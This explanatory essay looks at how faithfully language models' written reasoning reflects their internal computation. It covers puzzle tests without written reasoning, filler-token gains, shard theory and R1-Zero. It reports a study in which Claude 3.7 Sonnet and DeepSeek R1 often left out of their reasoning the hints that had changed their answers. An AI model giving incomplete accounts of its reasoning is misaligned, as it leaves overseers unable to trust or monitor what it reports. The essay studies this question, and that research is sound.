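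The LessWrong post on Astra suggests that writing is only part of the explanation. It tested models on puzzles with no written reasoning and got these results.

| Puzzle | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number grid with arithmetic constraints | 3% | 15% |

Astra does a lot of look-ahead internally, as the chess network Leela does. It does much worse on the two grid puzzles, where a choice in one square can conflict with many others and a solver usually has to try something and undo it. Writing out steps may be most useful for this kind of trial and error.

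The post estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can do half of the tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. Astra did almost perfectly on ten of the tests, which left the curve poorly determined, so the researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that it would fail them all. The estimate depends on this assumption, because with the real tests alone the point estimate was 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. One commenter thought the data supported only "somewhere north of 8 minutes". According to a fuller summary of the post, the UK's AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

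The researchers also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question. The numbers contained no information, but they let the network do more computation before answering. Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics, which had been about 77 per cent, rose by about 12 percentage points. Some of the computation that leads to an answer therefore doesn't appear in the text the model writes.

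Written reasoning can also leave out things that mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. A chain of reasoning is thus more like a think-aloud protocol than a complete record of the process. It can be good evidence about which options the model considered, but weaker evidence about why it chose one of them.

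In shard theory, Turner described shards as adding to the scores of possible next thoughts, a metaphor that is literally true of how a language model scores and chooses its next word. When the model reasons in writing, any learned tendency that raises the score of some words can steer a whole chain of reasoning, including which subgoals the model sets. Shard theory has always allowed for a planner, so a model that plans in writing doesn't refute it.

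Critics on LessWrong think that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but will fail as models become better at reflecting on themselves. A chain of reasoning is an obvious place for Ruthenis's value compilation to happen. A model could write down two conflicting aims, find a principle that covers both, and follow that principle from then on. The finding that errors become more random with longer reasoning gives no sign that this is happening, but the experiment didn't test values. Shard theorists also have a weak explanation for an agent that sticks to a user's goal for hours across very different situations. They can always credit a shard for following instructions, but that would explain almost any behaviour.

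A language model's written reasoning is weak evidence for Wentworth's account of the shopping trip, even when it resembles human planning. A model planning a busy week may well start with the free hours and choose the store later. But it learned from a great deal of text in which people describe how they plan, solve problems and change their minds. It would write this way whether those descriptions were accurate or were tidy stories that people tell afterwards. The model that claimed to carry the 1 had learned such a description.

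Training by reward weakens this objection a little. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to solve problems without showing it worked examples of reasoning. The training rewarded correct answers in the required format, and the model came to write longer chains of reasoning in which it checked and revised earlier steps. This suggests that checking is useful, and not only something people say they do. But R1-Zero had already been trained on internet text, which includes many descriptions of people checking their work.
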